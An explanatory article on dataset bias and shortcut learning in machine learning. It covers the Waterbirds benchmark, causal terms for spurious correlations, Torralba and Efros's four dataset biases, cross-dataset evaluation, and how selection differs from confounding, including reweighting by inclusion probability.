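# Taxonomies of dataset bias and shortcut types in machine learning

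## Shortcuts, spurious correlations and the causal terms used to sort them

Dataset bias, in machine learning, is a systematic mismatch between the examples a model learns from and the situations in which people later use it. Given enough labelled photographs, a model learns whatever visual patterns accompany the label "cow", including grass if nearly every cow in the dataset stands on it. The model can then recognise cows in a pasture but fail to recognise them on a beach (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). Misleading patterns can come from the choice of what to photograph, the camera, the people who wrote the labels, or facts about the world that the dataset accurately reflects. Researchers have been sorting these sources into types since at least 2011. The types matter because a fix that works for one can be useless for another.

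### Birds and backgrounds

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with one small dataset, Waterbirds. To make it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Each picture has a *label*, the answer the model should give: "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl, "landbird" for everything else. A *feature* is anything in the picture that a model could use, from a single pixel to something a person would name, such as the shape of a beak or the blue behind it. The model receives only the pictures and labels, with nothing marking the bird as the part the label describes.

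In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the counts:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

This mix of cases is the *training distribution*. The *test distribution* is the mix in the pictures that researchers hold back to check the model. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately made it different, so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

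Of the 1,241 training pictures with water in them, 85% show a waterbird, compared with 23% of the whole training set. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures (95.0%) correctly, but it would do no better than chance on the test set.

Ordinary training has no defence against such a rule. Its name is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), and it adjusts the model to make the average error over the training examples as small as possible:

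(1/n) × Σ loss(prediction for xᵢ, yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label and n the number of examples. Nothing in the formula mentions which features the prediction may use, and only 240 pictures contradict the background rule. To see the damage, Sagawa and colleagues split the test pictures into four groups, one for each pairing of label and background, and computed the accuracy within each. The lowest of the four is the *worst-group accuracy*. A standard image network trained by ERM scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average looks so healthy partly because they weighted the test groups by their share of the training set, where waterbirds on land make up 1.2%.

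The same network had scored 100% on every group in training, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted those exceptions without learning a rule that carried over to new ones. When the researchers stopped training after a single pass through the data, before the network could memorise the exceptions, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what it would score by classifying on background alone.

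Newer methods have surpassed the 2019 scores. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A²*, fitted a simple linear classifier to the output of large pretrained image networks, without using any information about the groups. Worst-group accuracy was 72.7% with a network of 21 million parameters and 92.8% with one of 1.1 billion, while the best methods in their comparison reach about 96%. Some of the remaining error may have little to do with backgrounds, since the original labels contain mistakes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a version with corrected labels.

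Results are harder to explain for models that classify images from a text description alone, with no training on Waterbirds. OpenCLIP, which matches images to captions, got 46.9% on its worst group in tests by Rammohan and colleagues. Roder and Schweighofer got 70.6% from Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text, even though their prompt told it to ignore the background. The 95-to-5 split cannot explain these scores, because the models were not trained on it. The most likely source is the pretraining data, in which waterbirds presumably tend to sit on water, though the unusual class names may also play a part.

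### From a correlation to a shortcut

A *spurious correlation* is a statistical association in the data between the label and a feature that someone judges irrelevant or unreliable for the task. A *shortcut* is a decision rule a model learns that works on the training distribution by using an unintended cue, and that fails when the cue is no longer correlated with the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) makes the same distinction, which matters because a correlation can be present in the data without any model using it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious correlations in sound recordings and found that its classifiers used four of them as shortcuts.

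Whether a spurious correlation in the data is harmful depends partly on the model trained on it. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It classified new pictures with the same layout perfectly but did no better than chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it looks for the same pattern everywhere in the image.

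Spurious correlation is hard to define with a formula. In *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, an attribute *a* is spuriously correlated with a label *y* when P(y | a) differs from P(y) in the training data. A water background meets this definition in the Waterbirds dataset, where 85% of training images with water show waterbirds, against 23% of all training images. Webbed feet would also meet it, because the definition covers every informative attribute. Deciding which of these attributes are illegitimate requires a separate judgement.

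*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature more strictly, as one that during training, but not once the model is in use, carries information about the label beyond what the core feature carries. This excludes webbed feet, but taken literally it also excludes the Waterbirds background. The species determines the label, so anyone who can see the bird perfectly learns nothing more about the label from the background, even in the training set. The definition covers the background only if it allows for the fact that networks extract the bird imperfectly, but then what counts as spurious depends on how good the network is.

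Low worst-group accuracy may reflect a shortcut, but it may also mean that 56 training examples are too few to learn from. Changing only the cue gives better evidence. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the group framework to AI agents that choose between a search engine and a Python interpreter. In training, an irrelevant formatting cue always accompanied the factual questions, which called for search. When the experimenters added the cue to a mathematics problem, the agent chose the search engine.

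### Chains, forks and colliders

Statisticians draw arrows to describe where a correlation comes from. An arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. Holding a variable fixed is called *conditioning* on it, which *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) defines as adjusting for the variable in the analysis or restricting the analysis to certain values of it. The opening chapter of Judea Pearl's *Causality* (2009) has an example about a pavement that contains all the patterns one needs.

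In a **chain**, one variable affects a second, which affects a third, as in rain → wet pavement → slippery pavement. Rain and slipperiness are correlated. But if we already know the pavement is wet, whether rain or something else wetted it makes no difference to how slippery it is. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain removes the correlation between its ends.

In a **fork**, such as rain ← season → sprinkler, the arrows point outwards from the middle variable. The season affects the rain, and someone sets the sprinkler in advance according to the season, so the two correlate although neither affects the other. Within any one season the correlation disappears. The middle variable is the common cause, or *confounder*. Bashir and colleagues imagine a study in which people with more bookshelves have less gum disease. Wealth and education affect both, and buying a bookshelf would not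 reduce anyone's gum disease. Machine-learning papers often call the shortcut feature itself a "confounder", which Steinmann and colleagues advise against. In the causal sense, the confounder is the common cause behind the feature.

A **collider** has arrows pointing into it from both sides, as in rain → wet pavement ← sprinkler. Conditioning on a collider creates a correlation between its causes rather than removing one. Within a given season, rain and sprinkler are unrelated, but once we know that the pavement is wet, ruling out rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. Conditioning on something further downstream, such as slipperiness, has the same effect. Pearl's other illustration is a graduate school that admits people for high grades or for exceptional musical talent. Among its students, the two are negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated in the population, because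 a student with poor grades must have been admitted for musical talent.

The school example is relevant to datasets because the conditioning happened through admission, without anyone performing an adjustment. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* makes the general point that when two variables both affect whether a case enters the sample, analysing the sample already conditions on a collider. Hospital patients are the classic example.

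Chains and forks both produce a correlation that disappears after conditioning on the middle variable, so researchers cannot distinguish them from the data alone. Conditioning on the middle variable also removes the spurious correlation in a fork but creates one in a collider. Resolving either problem requires knowing how the data were generated.

In the causal graph of Waterbirds, an arrow runs directly from label to background, because Sagawa and colleagues chose each background based on the label. Steinmann and colleagues instead draw the dataset as a fork, in which a bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. The fork is a reasonable picture of nature, but it is wrong for this dataset.

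### Predicting effects and predicting causes

An input can cause its label or be caused by it, and Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the direction determines what stays stable when conditions change. Using a genetic sequence to predict how a cell will splice it is *causal* prediction, from cause to effect. Reading a handwritten 7 is *anticausal* because the writer's intention to write a 7 produced the image, and the model infers that intention from the image.

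Their central assumption is that the mechanism turning causes into effects has no connection with how common the various causes are. If one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change with it. Write X for the input and Y for the label. In the causal direction the mechanism is P(Y | X), exactly what the model is trying to learn, so new kinds of input leave the correct rule as it was. (A model fitted to limited data may still do badly on inputs it has rarely met.) In the anticausal direction the stable part is P(X | Y), and the quantity the model needs comes from Bayes' rule:

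P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y) / P(X)

If waterbirds became more common, the right answer for a blurred picture would shift towards "waterbird", although waterbirds looked the same as ever.

The paper argues for this from assumptions and proves no theorems. It also sets hidden confounders aside, so its two-variable model only partly covers shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds shown against water drops from 95% in training to 50% in the test set, so P(X | Y) changes when it should stay constant. The bird's own appearance given the label does stay constant, which explains fairly precisely why the bird is a safer cue than the background.

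The causal direction depends as much on how people collected the data as on the task. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) sorts language tasks on this basis. If annotators read a text and then labeled it, the text caused the label. If the text came from a hidden property that the model must recover, such as an unseen prompt, the label caused the text. Translation datasets typically contain examples of both directions.

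### What "spurious" means

In statistics a correlation is spurious when it is non-causal, the product of chance or of a common cause. Few machine-learning researchers use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 287 papers according to the reason each gave for objecting to a correlation. Only 12 of them (4%) relied on causality. The rest of the reasons fell into four "frames":

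| Frame | A model should use correlations that… | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

A paper could count under several frames, so the shares need not add up to 100%. They also reflect only what was written in papers that already had at least one citation. Bell and Wang derived the frames from a first batch of 65 papers and then applied them to the rest, so it is a little less surprising that the rest fitted. These limitations less easily explain why the causal definition was nearly absent.

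The same cue can be acceptable under one frame and not another. Online abuse disproportionately targets minority groups, so the words "gay" and "lesbian" correlate with toxicity in collections of comments. This correlation is stable over time, so a toxicity filter may use it by the standard of generalizability, but not by the standard of harmfulness, because the filter will then flag people who are merely describing themselves. A larger and more representative sample of comments would not help, since the correlation would be just as strong.

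The textbook definition can also be stricter than the working ones. Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious under the textbook definition, but it could still be used to predict tides. Even the Waterbirds background is spurious only relative to a task. If the task is to identify the habitat instead of the kind of bird, the water is the relevant feature.

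### What a taxonomy can sort by

One way to sort spurious correlations is by how they entered the data. Steinmann and colleagues, whose own taxonomy mainly classifies detection and mitigation methods, call a correlation *world-induced* if it already exists outside the dataset, as with waterbirds and water, and *sampling-induced* if the collection process created it. Their example of the second is a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures.

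A taxonomy can also group cues by what they look like, such as a background, a texture, a mark in the corner or a telltale word. Appearance is the easiest property to see, and it guides some repairs. For example, the method of Rammohan and colleagues crops each image around its main object, which removes most of the water in the background but would leave a signature printed across the bird.

Shortcuts can also be classified by how the cue relates causally to the label. The cue may cause the label, be an effect of it, share a common cause with it (a confounder), or be correlated with it because the data were selected on a common effect (a collider). A single shortcut can be classified in more than one of these ways. In Waterbirds, for example, the correlation between background and bird type imitates one found in nature, but the dataset's makers chose its strength and created the causal link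 themselves.

A distinction is useful for repairing a model if the cases on its two sides need different remedies. The distinction between a "shortcut" and "Clever Hans behaviour", named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading people's faces, is not useful in this sense because the two terms cover the same problem. The distinction between training sets with and without counterexamples is useful. Roder and Schweighofer tried a popular remedy that retrains only the last layer of the network on data balanced across the groups. It reached 90.7% accuracy on the worst group with the 240 counterexamples in the training set, but only 15.1% without them, which was worse than the 33.4% of plain ERM. Their own method, which pastes the birds onto new backgrounds, still reached about 92% without the counterexamples.

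## The four dataset biases named in 2011

The first widely used list of dataset biases sorts them by where they come from. Torralba and Efros (2011) drew it up in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* for object recognition, the task of finding things such as cars and people in photographs. Researchers had built each new dataset partly in reaction to the last. Caltech-101, for example, replaced polished stock photographs with pictures of 101 kinds of object found through Google. Those pictures mostly showed one object in the centre, so researchers built LabelMe from cluttered scenes instead. Torralba and Efros thought the new datasets kept repeating much the same biases in different forms because nobody had clearly described the types of bias and their sources.

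### The four types

*Selection bias* arises when a dataset contains mostly particular kinds of image, such as street scenes, nature scenes or whatever a search engine returns for a keyword. *Capture bias* arises when photographers photograph an object in similar ways. They nearly always put it in the centre of the frame, and when Torralba and Efros searched Google for mugs, almost all the handles pointed to the right.

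*Category bias*, or *label bias*, comes from poorly defined categories. Two people may label the same kind of thing differently, such as "grass" and "lawn", or "painting" and "picture".

*Negative-set bias* occurs when a dataset's negative examples, those without the object, represent the rest of the world badly. Boats nearly always appear on water, so a classifier can identify them by detecting water unless its training set also includes rivers, lakes and seas without boats. This bias can also make a classifier overconfident.

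Torralba and Efros offered the four biases as likely explanations for an experimental result. They considered selection bias "clearly" present and capture bias "probably" present. The boundaries between the four are also loose. The right-handed mugs may reflect how people photograph mugs, which would be capture bias, or how the search engine ranks pictures, which would be selection bias. Later papers often kept only three of the four. *Salient Object Detection* (2014), a survey of methods for finding the most eye-catching object in an image, leaves out label bias. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015), keep label bias but do not list selection bias separately. They say that what statisticians call sample selection bias mainly corresponds to capture bias.

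### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Measuring a dataset's bias directly would require comparing it with the visual world, but any sample of the visual world is another dataset that may have its own biases. Torralba and Efros therefore compared datasets with one another. In one check, they found that a classifier can often identify which dataset an image came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, got the same result with three large modern datasets. Their classifier identified the right one 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

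The main check was to train a classifier on one dataset and test it on the others. Torralba and Efros used six datasets: SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC. All six had boxes drawn around cars and people, so they could be used for both *classification*, deciding whether an image contains a car, and *detection*, finding the box around each car. Each classification model was trained on 500 positive and 2,000 negative examples and tested on 50 positives and 1,000 negatives. Each detection model was trained on 100 positives and 1,000 negatives and tested on 10 positives and 20,000 negatives. The models were support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, and they used hand-designed image features.

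The score is *average precision*, which is high when the model ranks the true cars above everything else. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one would score about 5 on the classification test. The percent drop compares a model's score on its own dataset's test images with its mean score on the other five:

drop = (own − mean of others) / own

For car classification the results were:

| Trained on | Own test set | Mean of the other five | Drop |
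|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |

The average drop was 47% for classifying people and 36% for detecting them. The paper reports a 48% drop for detecting cars, but its averages of 72.4 and 44.8 give a drop of 38%.

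### Easy and hard test sets

Some of the drops for "person" are negative, meaning that a classifier scored higher on average on other datasets than on its own. The ImageNet classifier scored 20.7 on its own test set and 33.9 on average elsewhere, a drop of −63%. The high average comes entirely from Caltech-101 (76.7) and MSRC (61.0), and on the other three datasets the classifier scored between 8.9 and 11.8. The "person" images in Caltech-101 are mostly portraits, which are easy to recognise. On all five datasets, the ImageNet classifier scored lower than a classifier trained on that dataset's own images, which scored 99.6 on Caltech-101. The percentage drop doesn't show this bias because it compares scores from tests of unequal difficulty.

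The same flaw exaggerates the contrast between PASCAL and Caltech-101 in the table. On the four test sets that are new to both, the PASCAL car classifier averages 29.7 and the Caltech-101 one 28.5. Their drops of 7% and 73% differ mainly because Caltech-101's own test is so easy. The gap is much larger in car detection, where PASCAL averages about 61 and Caltech-101 about 25 on the same four test sets. Torralba and Efros concluded that Caltech-101 "should have been retired long ago", and their detection results support this much better than their car classification results do. The flaw doesn't affect the overall fall from 53.4 to 27.5, because both averages weight all six test sets equally.

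Tommasi and colleagues object to the percent drop for another reason: losing 75% of a score of 100 is not the same as losing 75% of a score of 25. They propose a cross-dataset measure, CD, based on the absolute difference:

CD = 1 / (1 + e^(−(own − mean of others)/100))

CD values above 0.5 indicate bias. CD and percent drop can disagree. When Tommasi and colleagues gave a classifier trained on Caltech-256 better image features, its percent drop fell from 51.5% to 47.9%, while CD rose from 0.53 to 0.58 because the score on its own dataset had nearly tripled. CD cannot exceed 0.73 because the difference between scores cannot exceed 100, although they describe its range as 0 to 1. CD also subtracts scores on different test sets, so differences in their difficulty still affect it.

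### What a borrowed example is worth

Torralba and Efros had a second measure, which avoids this problem by using a single test set. Write APᵢⱼ(n) for the average precision of a model trained on n examples from dataset i and tested on dataset j. The *sample value* α of an example from i, when used for j, is the number that satisfies

APⱼⱼ(n) = APᵢⱼ(n/α)

If α is 0.5, a model needs twice as many borrowed examples as native ones to reach the same score.

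For LabelMe cars on the PASCAL test, α is 0.26, so matching PASCAL's 1,250 car examples would take 1,250 / 0.26, or about 4,800, from LabelMe. Improving performance further takes far more data, because average precision grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. Torralba and Efros estimated that an improvement of perhaps 10% would require ten times as many examples. That is 12,500 cars from PASCAL or 12,500 / 0.26 ≈ 48,000 from LabelMe, which they round to 50,000.

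The relative value of a sample depends on which dataset is used for testing. On the LabelMe test, a PASCAL car is worth 0.50 of a LabelMe car. Cars from other datasets were always worth less than cars from the test dataset, with values ranging from 0.91 for SUN09 cars on LabelMe to 0 for any other dataset's cars on Caltech-101. Torralba and Efros saw no theoretical reason for this and attributed it to the strength of the biases. They estimated α by plotting average precision against the amount of data for each training set, then shifting one curve horizontally until it matched the other. Using a single value per pair therefore assumes that the curves stay the same horizontal distance apart at every amount of data.

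### The proposed remedies

Torralba and Efros advised anyone building a dataset to run these tests early, and suggested remedies for three of the four biases:

| Bias | Remedy | Drawback they mention |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Use several sources, such as search engines in different countries, or start from a large unlabelled collection and crowdsource the labels | Keyword searches return only particular kinds of image |
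| Capture | Flip images left to right, shift or distort them slightly, crop them automatically | Flipping reverses any text |
| Negative-set | Add negatives from other datasets, or use existing algorithms to find difficult ones in a large unlabelled collection and check them by hand | The second method biases the dataset against those algorithms |
| Label | None | |

The other remedies do not correct label bias. Flipping a picture of a lawn does not change its label, and crowdsourcing could make labels less consistent by involving more people. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) addresses the problem for driving datasets, whose categories often do not match. For example, the class "vehicle" in the Waymo dataset covers five classes in Cityscapes and nine in nuImages. The paper's method transfers labels between datasets so that their categories match.

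### Why a drop does not reveal its cause

The MSRC car classifier scored 68.4 on its own test set and 9.3 on SUN09's. SUN09 may show cars in different kinds of scene (selection), from different angles (capture), under different rules about what to label (label bias) and among different things that are not cars (negative set). Any of these differences could lower the score, and all four can occur at once, so the drop alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. Measuring one bias's effect requires changing it while holding the others fixed, which Torralba and Efros did only for the negative set.

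A small drop in performance on other datasets does not show that a dataset is unbiased. If the mugs in every dataset have their handles on the right, a classifier that relies on handle position will do well on all of them but fail in a real kitchen, where handles point in any direction. Torralba and Efros remark that capture bias may be similar across datasets.

Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, estimated how much of the drop comes from mismatched category names. They trained the same type of detector on each of four datasets and tested it on all four, scoring only the categories that each pair shared. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detectors averaged 0.32 on their own datasets and 0.12 on the others. Replacing each predicted name with the closest name in the test dataset raised the scores by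 only 0.012 to 0.036, closing about an eighth of the gap. The rest of the gap may still include some label bias, because annotators who agree on names can differ about which objects to mark.

Badly labelled pictures are also easy to confuse with unfamiliar ones. In *Noise-Aware Generalization*, Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) examined a benchmark made from PASCAL, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09. By their counts, about 60% of the LabelMe images had unreliable labels, compared with 43% for SUN09, 14% for PASCAL and almost none for Caltech-101. Usually the label was incomplete, as when a picture labelled "person" also contained a car. They then tried a standard method that treats examples that are hard for a model to fit as mislabelled. Most of the examples it accepted as clean came from LabelMe, which had the worst labels, and it rejected most of SUN09.

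*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) offers a more general way to divide up a drop in performance. The method trains a classifier to tell the training examples from the new ones. Examples the classifier cannot place with confidence are common to both. If the model does worse on these when they come from the new data, the relation between input and label has changed. The rest of the drop comes from inputs that were familiar but hard, or that were rare or absent in training. The method needs some labelled examples from the new data, and its parts do not match the four biases. Selection and capture bias both change which inputs occur, so the method does not separate their effects.

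Some drops in accuracy have a cause other than the four biases. ImageNet-v2 is a second test set for ImageNet, built by repeating the original procedure, yet models lost 11.7 points of accuracy on it. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a statistical bias in how the two sets were matched for image quality. Correcting it left only about 3.6 points unexplained.

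### Training around the bias

One response is to correct for the differences between datasets without working out their causes. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, a team that included Torralba and Efros, trained on several datasets at once and split each classifier in two:

wᵢ = w + Δᵢ

Here w is a set of weights that all the datasets share, intended to describe what a car looks like in the visual world at large, and Δᵢ is an offset for dataset i. Training minimises

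½‖w‖² + (λ/2) Σ‖Δᵢ‖² + C₁ × (errors of w on all datasets) + C₂ × (errors of each w + Δᵢ on dataset i)

The shared weights w have to work on every dataset, with each offset needing to help only on its own. A very large λ forces the offsets to zero, which amounts to pooling all the data, and λ = 0 leaves them unrestricted. Khosla and colleagues discard the offsets and use w alone for a dataset the model was not trained on.

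They tested the method on PASCAL, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09 with five categories: birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. An ordinary SVM for cars averaged 0.743 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when trained separately for each dataset, but only 0.699 when trained on all four together. The shared weights scored 0.709, and adding the right offset raised this to 0.742. On datasets left out of training, the shared weights beat the pooled SVM by 2.8 percentage points in classification and 0.7 in detection.

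The offsets reflected recognisable patterns in their datasets. The SUN09 offset gave weight to the sky, because cars in SUN09 are often on open highways, and the Caltech-101 offset favoured cars seen from the side. The first looks like selection bias and the second like capture bias, but the method stores both kinds in the same vector. It does not show how to build a better dataset, although it can reduce the combined effect of these biases.

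By 2015 neural networks had replaced hand-designed features, and many researchers hoped this had solved the problem of dataset bias. Tommasi and colleagues tested this with DeCAF, a set of features from the inner layers of a network trained on ImageNet. The gain was sometimes large. A classifier trained on cars from ETH80, a collection of toys, scored about 25 on photographs of real cars with the old features and 90.9 with DeCAF. A classifier trained on ETH80's cows scored 90.1 on that collection's own test images but less than 8 on each of the other three datasets.

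Tommasi and colleagues also ran the cow test with negatives taken from the training dataset, so that only the cows were unfamiliar. With DeCAF, the drop shrank from 78% to 41% for a classifier trained on MSRC images and from 60% to 32% for one trained on SUN. Much of the original drop for these two datasets therefore came from unfamiliar backgrounds and objects rather than unfamiliar cows. The drop for ETH80 hardly changed (from 93% to 88%), and PASCAL's rose slightly, so the share due to negatives varies widely between datasets. The tests were also small, with only 18 positive images each.

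With the old features, the method of Khosla and colleagues still helped in most cases, but with DeCAF features it usually did worse than simple pooling. Tommasi and colleagues suggest that the richer features also describe each dataset's peculiarities in more detail, which leaves less for the datasets to share. A simpler technique, self-labelling, worked better. Tommasi and colleagues trained a classifier on images from the Bing search engine, used it to label images from the target dataset, added the two most confident per class to the training set and repeated this ten times. This consistently raised accuracy, though unlike the shared-weights method it requires unlabelled images from the target dataset.

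Training on several datasets and testing on an unseen one has since become a research field called *domain generalization*. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, cite earlier work in which plain empirical risk minimization (ERM) on the pooled data outperformed most methods designed for domain generalization. To find out how much recent progress comes from pretraining, they measured how closely a pretrained network matched each test image to its class name before it was trained on the source datasets. After training, accuracy was nearly perfect on the best-matched images and could be close to zero on the worst-matched. The newest methods did no better than older ones on the poorly matched images.

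## Selection and confounding

In the 2011 list, selection bias means that a dataset contains mostly certain kinds of images. Statisticians also use the term when the way cases enter a dataset makes an attribute, such as a background or a hospital, correlate with the label even though neither affects the other. A confounder can produce the same correlation without any selection.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) illustrates confounding and selection with online reviews. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers may be more likely to mark a review as helpful. Product type is then a confounder, and positive reviews collect more "helpful" votes. The selection example is a hypothetical dataset of films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent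 horror films do, the horror films in the dataset will have higher average scores, even if the two genres are equally good overall.

### Two coins, and a hidden third

Suppose the attribute A and the label Y are independent fair coins, so that 4,000 cases fall evenly into four cells of 1,000. A case enters the dataset with probability 0.9 if A = Y and 0.1 otherwise. On average the dataset then contains:

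| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 900 | 100 |
| A = 0 | 100 | 900 |

Among all 4,000 cases, P(Y = 1 | A = 1) is 0.5. In the dataset it is 900/1,000, or 0.9. A model that learned the rule "Y equals A" would be correct on 90% of the dataset but 50% of the population. Entry into the dataset is the collider because it depends on both A and Y.

Confounding can produce the same table. This time every case enters, but there is a hidden fair coin U. A equals U with probability q, and so, independently, does Y. A and Y agree when both match U or both differ from it, so they agree 90% of the time if

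q² + (1 − q)² = 0.9, which gives q = (1 + √0.8)/2 ≈ 0.947

With 2,000 cases, the expected counts are again 900, 100, 100 and 900. Because the two tables match in every cell, the process that produced them cannot be determined from A and Y alone, and collecting more cases in the same way would not help. A random sample of the population would help, because A and Y would agree half the time if selection had caused the correlation and 90% of the time if U had. Measuring U would also help, since among cases with U = 1 the label is 1 about 94.7% of the time whatever A is.

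Selection and confounding have different effects when a model is used outside its training data. Veitch and colleagues point out that a selection effect changes with the criterion for inclusion, for example when a model trained on much-reviewed films is used to rate all films. In the coin example, P(Y = 1 | A = 1) drops to 0.5 as soon as the model is applied to everyone. A confounded correlation lasts until the confounder changes. If U came up 1 only one time in ten, the same probability would fall from 0.9 to about 0.65.

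In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) try to infer the source of a correlation from how a model behaves. In their example, 90% of the zeros in a set of handwritten digits are red and 90% of the ones are green, the same proportions as in the table above. Networks trained on coloured digits like these did much worse on test images without the correlation. Qin and colleagues argue that the network could have generalised if the correlation came from a common cause, so it must come from a collider, which they take to be the network's own internal representation. The failure is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a network that receives the same images, colours and labels will learn the same thing whether a common cause or a selection rule produced them.

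### Reweighting by the probability of inclusion

If the inclusion probabilities are known, selection is reversible. Write s(a, y) for the probability that a case with A = a and Y = y enters the dataset. Then

P(a, y | included) = P(a, y) × s(a, y) / P(included)

so dividing each cell by s(a, y) restores the population's proportions. This is *inverse-probability reweighting*. In the coin example, each case in which A and Y agree gets a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1, and each case in which they disagree gets 1/0.1 = 10. The weighted counts are 900/0.9 = 1,000 and 100/0.1 = 1,000, and the correlation is gone. To train a model this way, one multiplies each example's loss by its weight.

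The same weights would also even out the confounded table, but there they would remove a correlation that exists in the population. This balancing can be sensible if A is an unreliable cue, but it does not correct a sampling error.

Balancing and reweighting to the population also give different results when the label and the confounder are correlated in the population itself. Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*, imagine a disease that affects a third of people and is twice as common in men as in women. Selection has made the link between disease and sex stronger in a training set of 10,000. They drop or duplicate cases until the proportions match the population. If there are as many men as women, men with the disease should make up 22% of the data and women with it 11%, whereas balancing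 would make these two shares equal.

Reweighting requires knowing the inclusion probabilities, which the dataset itself does not contain. If a dataset has 900 examples from one group and 100 from another, strong selection from an even population and no selection from an uneven one explain the counts equally well. The first calls for weights in the ratio 1 to 9, and the second calls for no weights. The right weights also depend on the population on which the model will be used. Chaibub Neto and colleagues describe two hospitals that each receive their city's most severe cases, one in a mostly white city and the other in a mostly non-white one. Severe disease is associated with being white in the first hospital's records and with being non-white in the second's.

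Empty cells are a separate problem, because if cases with A ≠ Y never enter the dataset, their weight is 1/0 and there are no examples to apply it to. This is why the retraining method failed on Waterbirds without counterexamples. Nearly empty cells reduce the effective sample size, because a few examples then carry most of the weight. This size is commonly calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case. The 2,000 weighted cases in the coin example are equivalent to about 720 equally weighted ones. With inclusion probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, they would be equivalent to only about 79. Preventing these problems is easier than correcting them, and a checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) advises researchers to make sure during data collection that potential confounders vary within every class.

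### Selection that only narrows coverage

Selection often leaves A and Y independent. The odds ratio of a two-by-two table, found by multiplying the two cells where A and Y agree and dividing by the product of the other two, shows when this happens. It equals 1 if A and Y are independent. Selection changes it by a simple factor:

odds ratio in dataset = odds ratio in population × [s(1,1) × s(0,0)] / [s(1,0) × s(0,1)]

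In the coin example the factor is (0.9 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.1) = 81. If inclusion instead depends on A alone, with probability 0.9 if A = 1 and 0.1 if A = 0, the factor is 1. The dataset then contains 1,800 cases with A = 1 and 200 with A = 0, but half of each have Y = 1, so A still does not predict the label. A dataset with few night-time photographs is narrow in this way if cars are as common in them as in the daytime ones. A model may do badly at night because it was trained on too few night-time photographs, and adding more should help. But when selection ties the attribute to the label, more examples from the same process preserve the correlation, so the dataset needs examples of the combinations that selection kept out.

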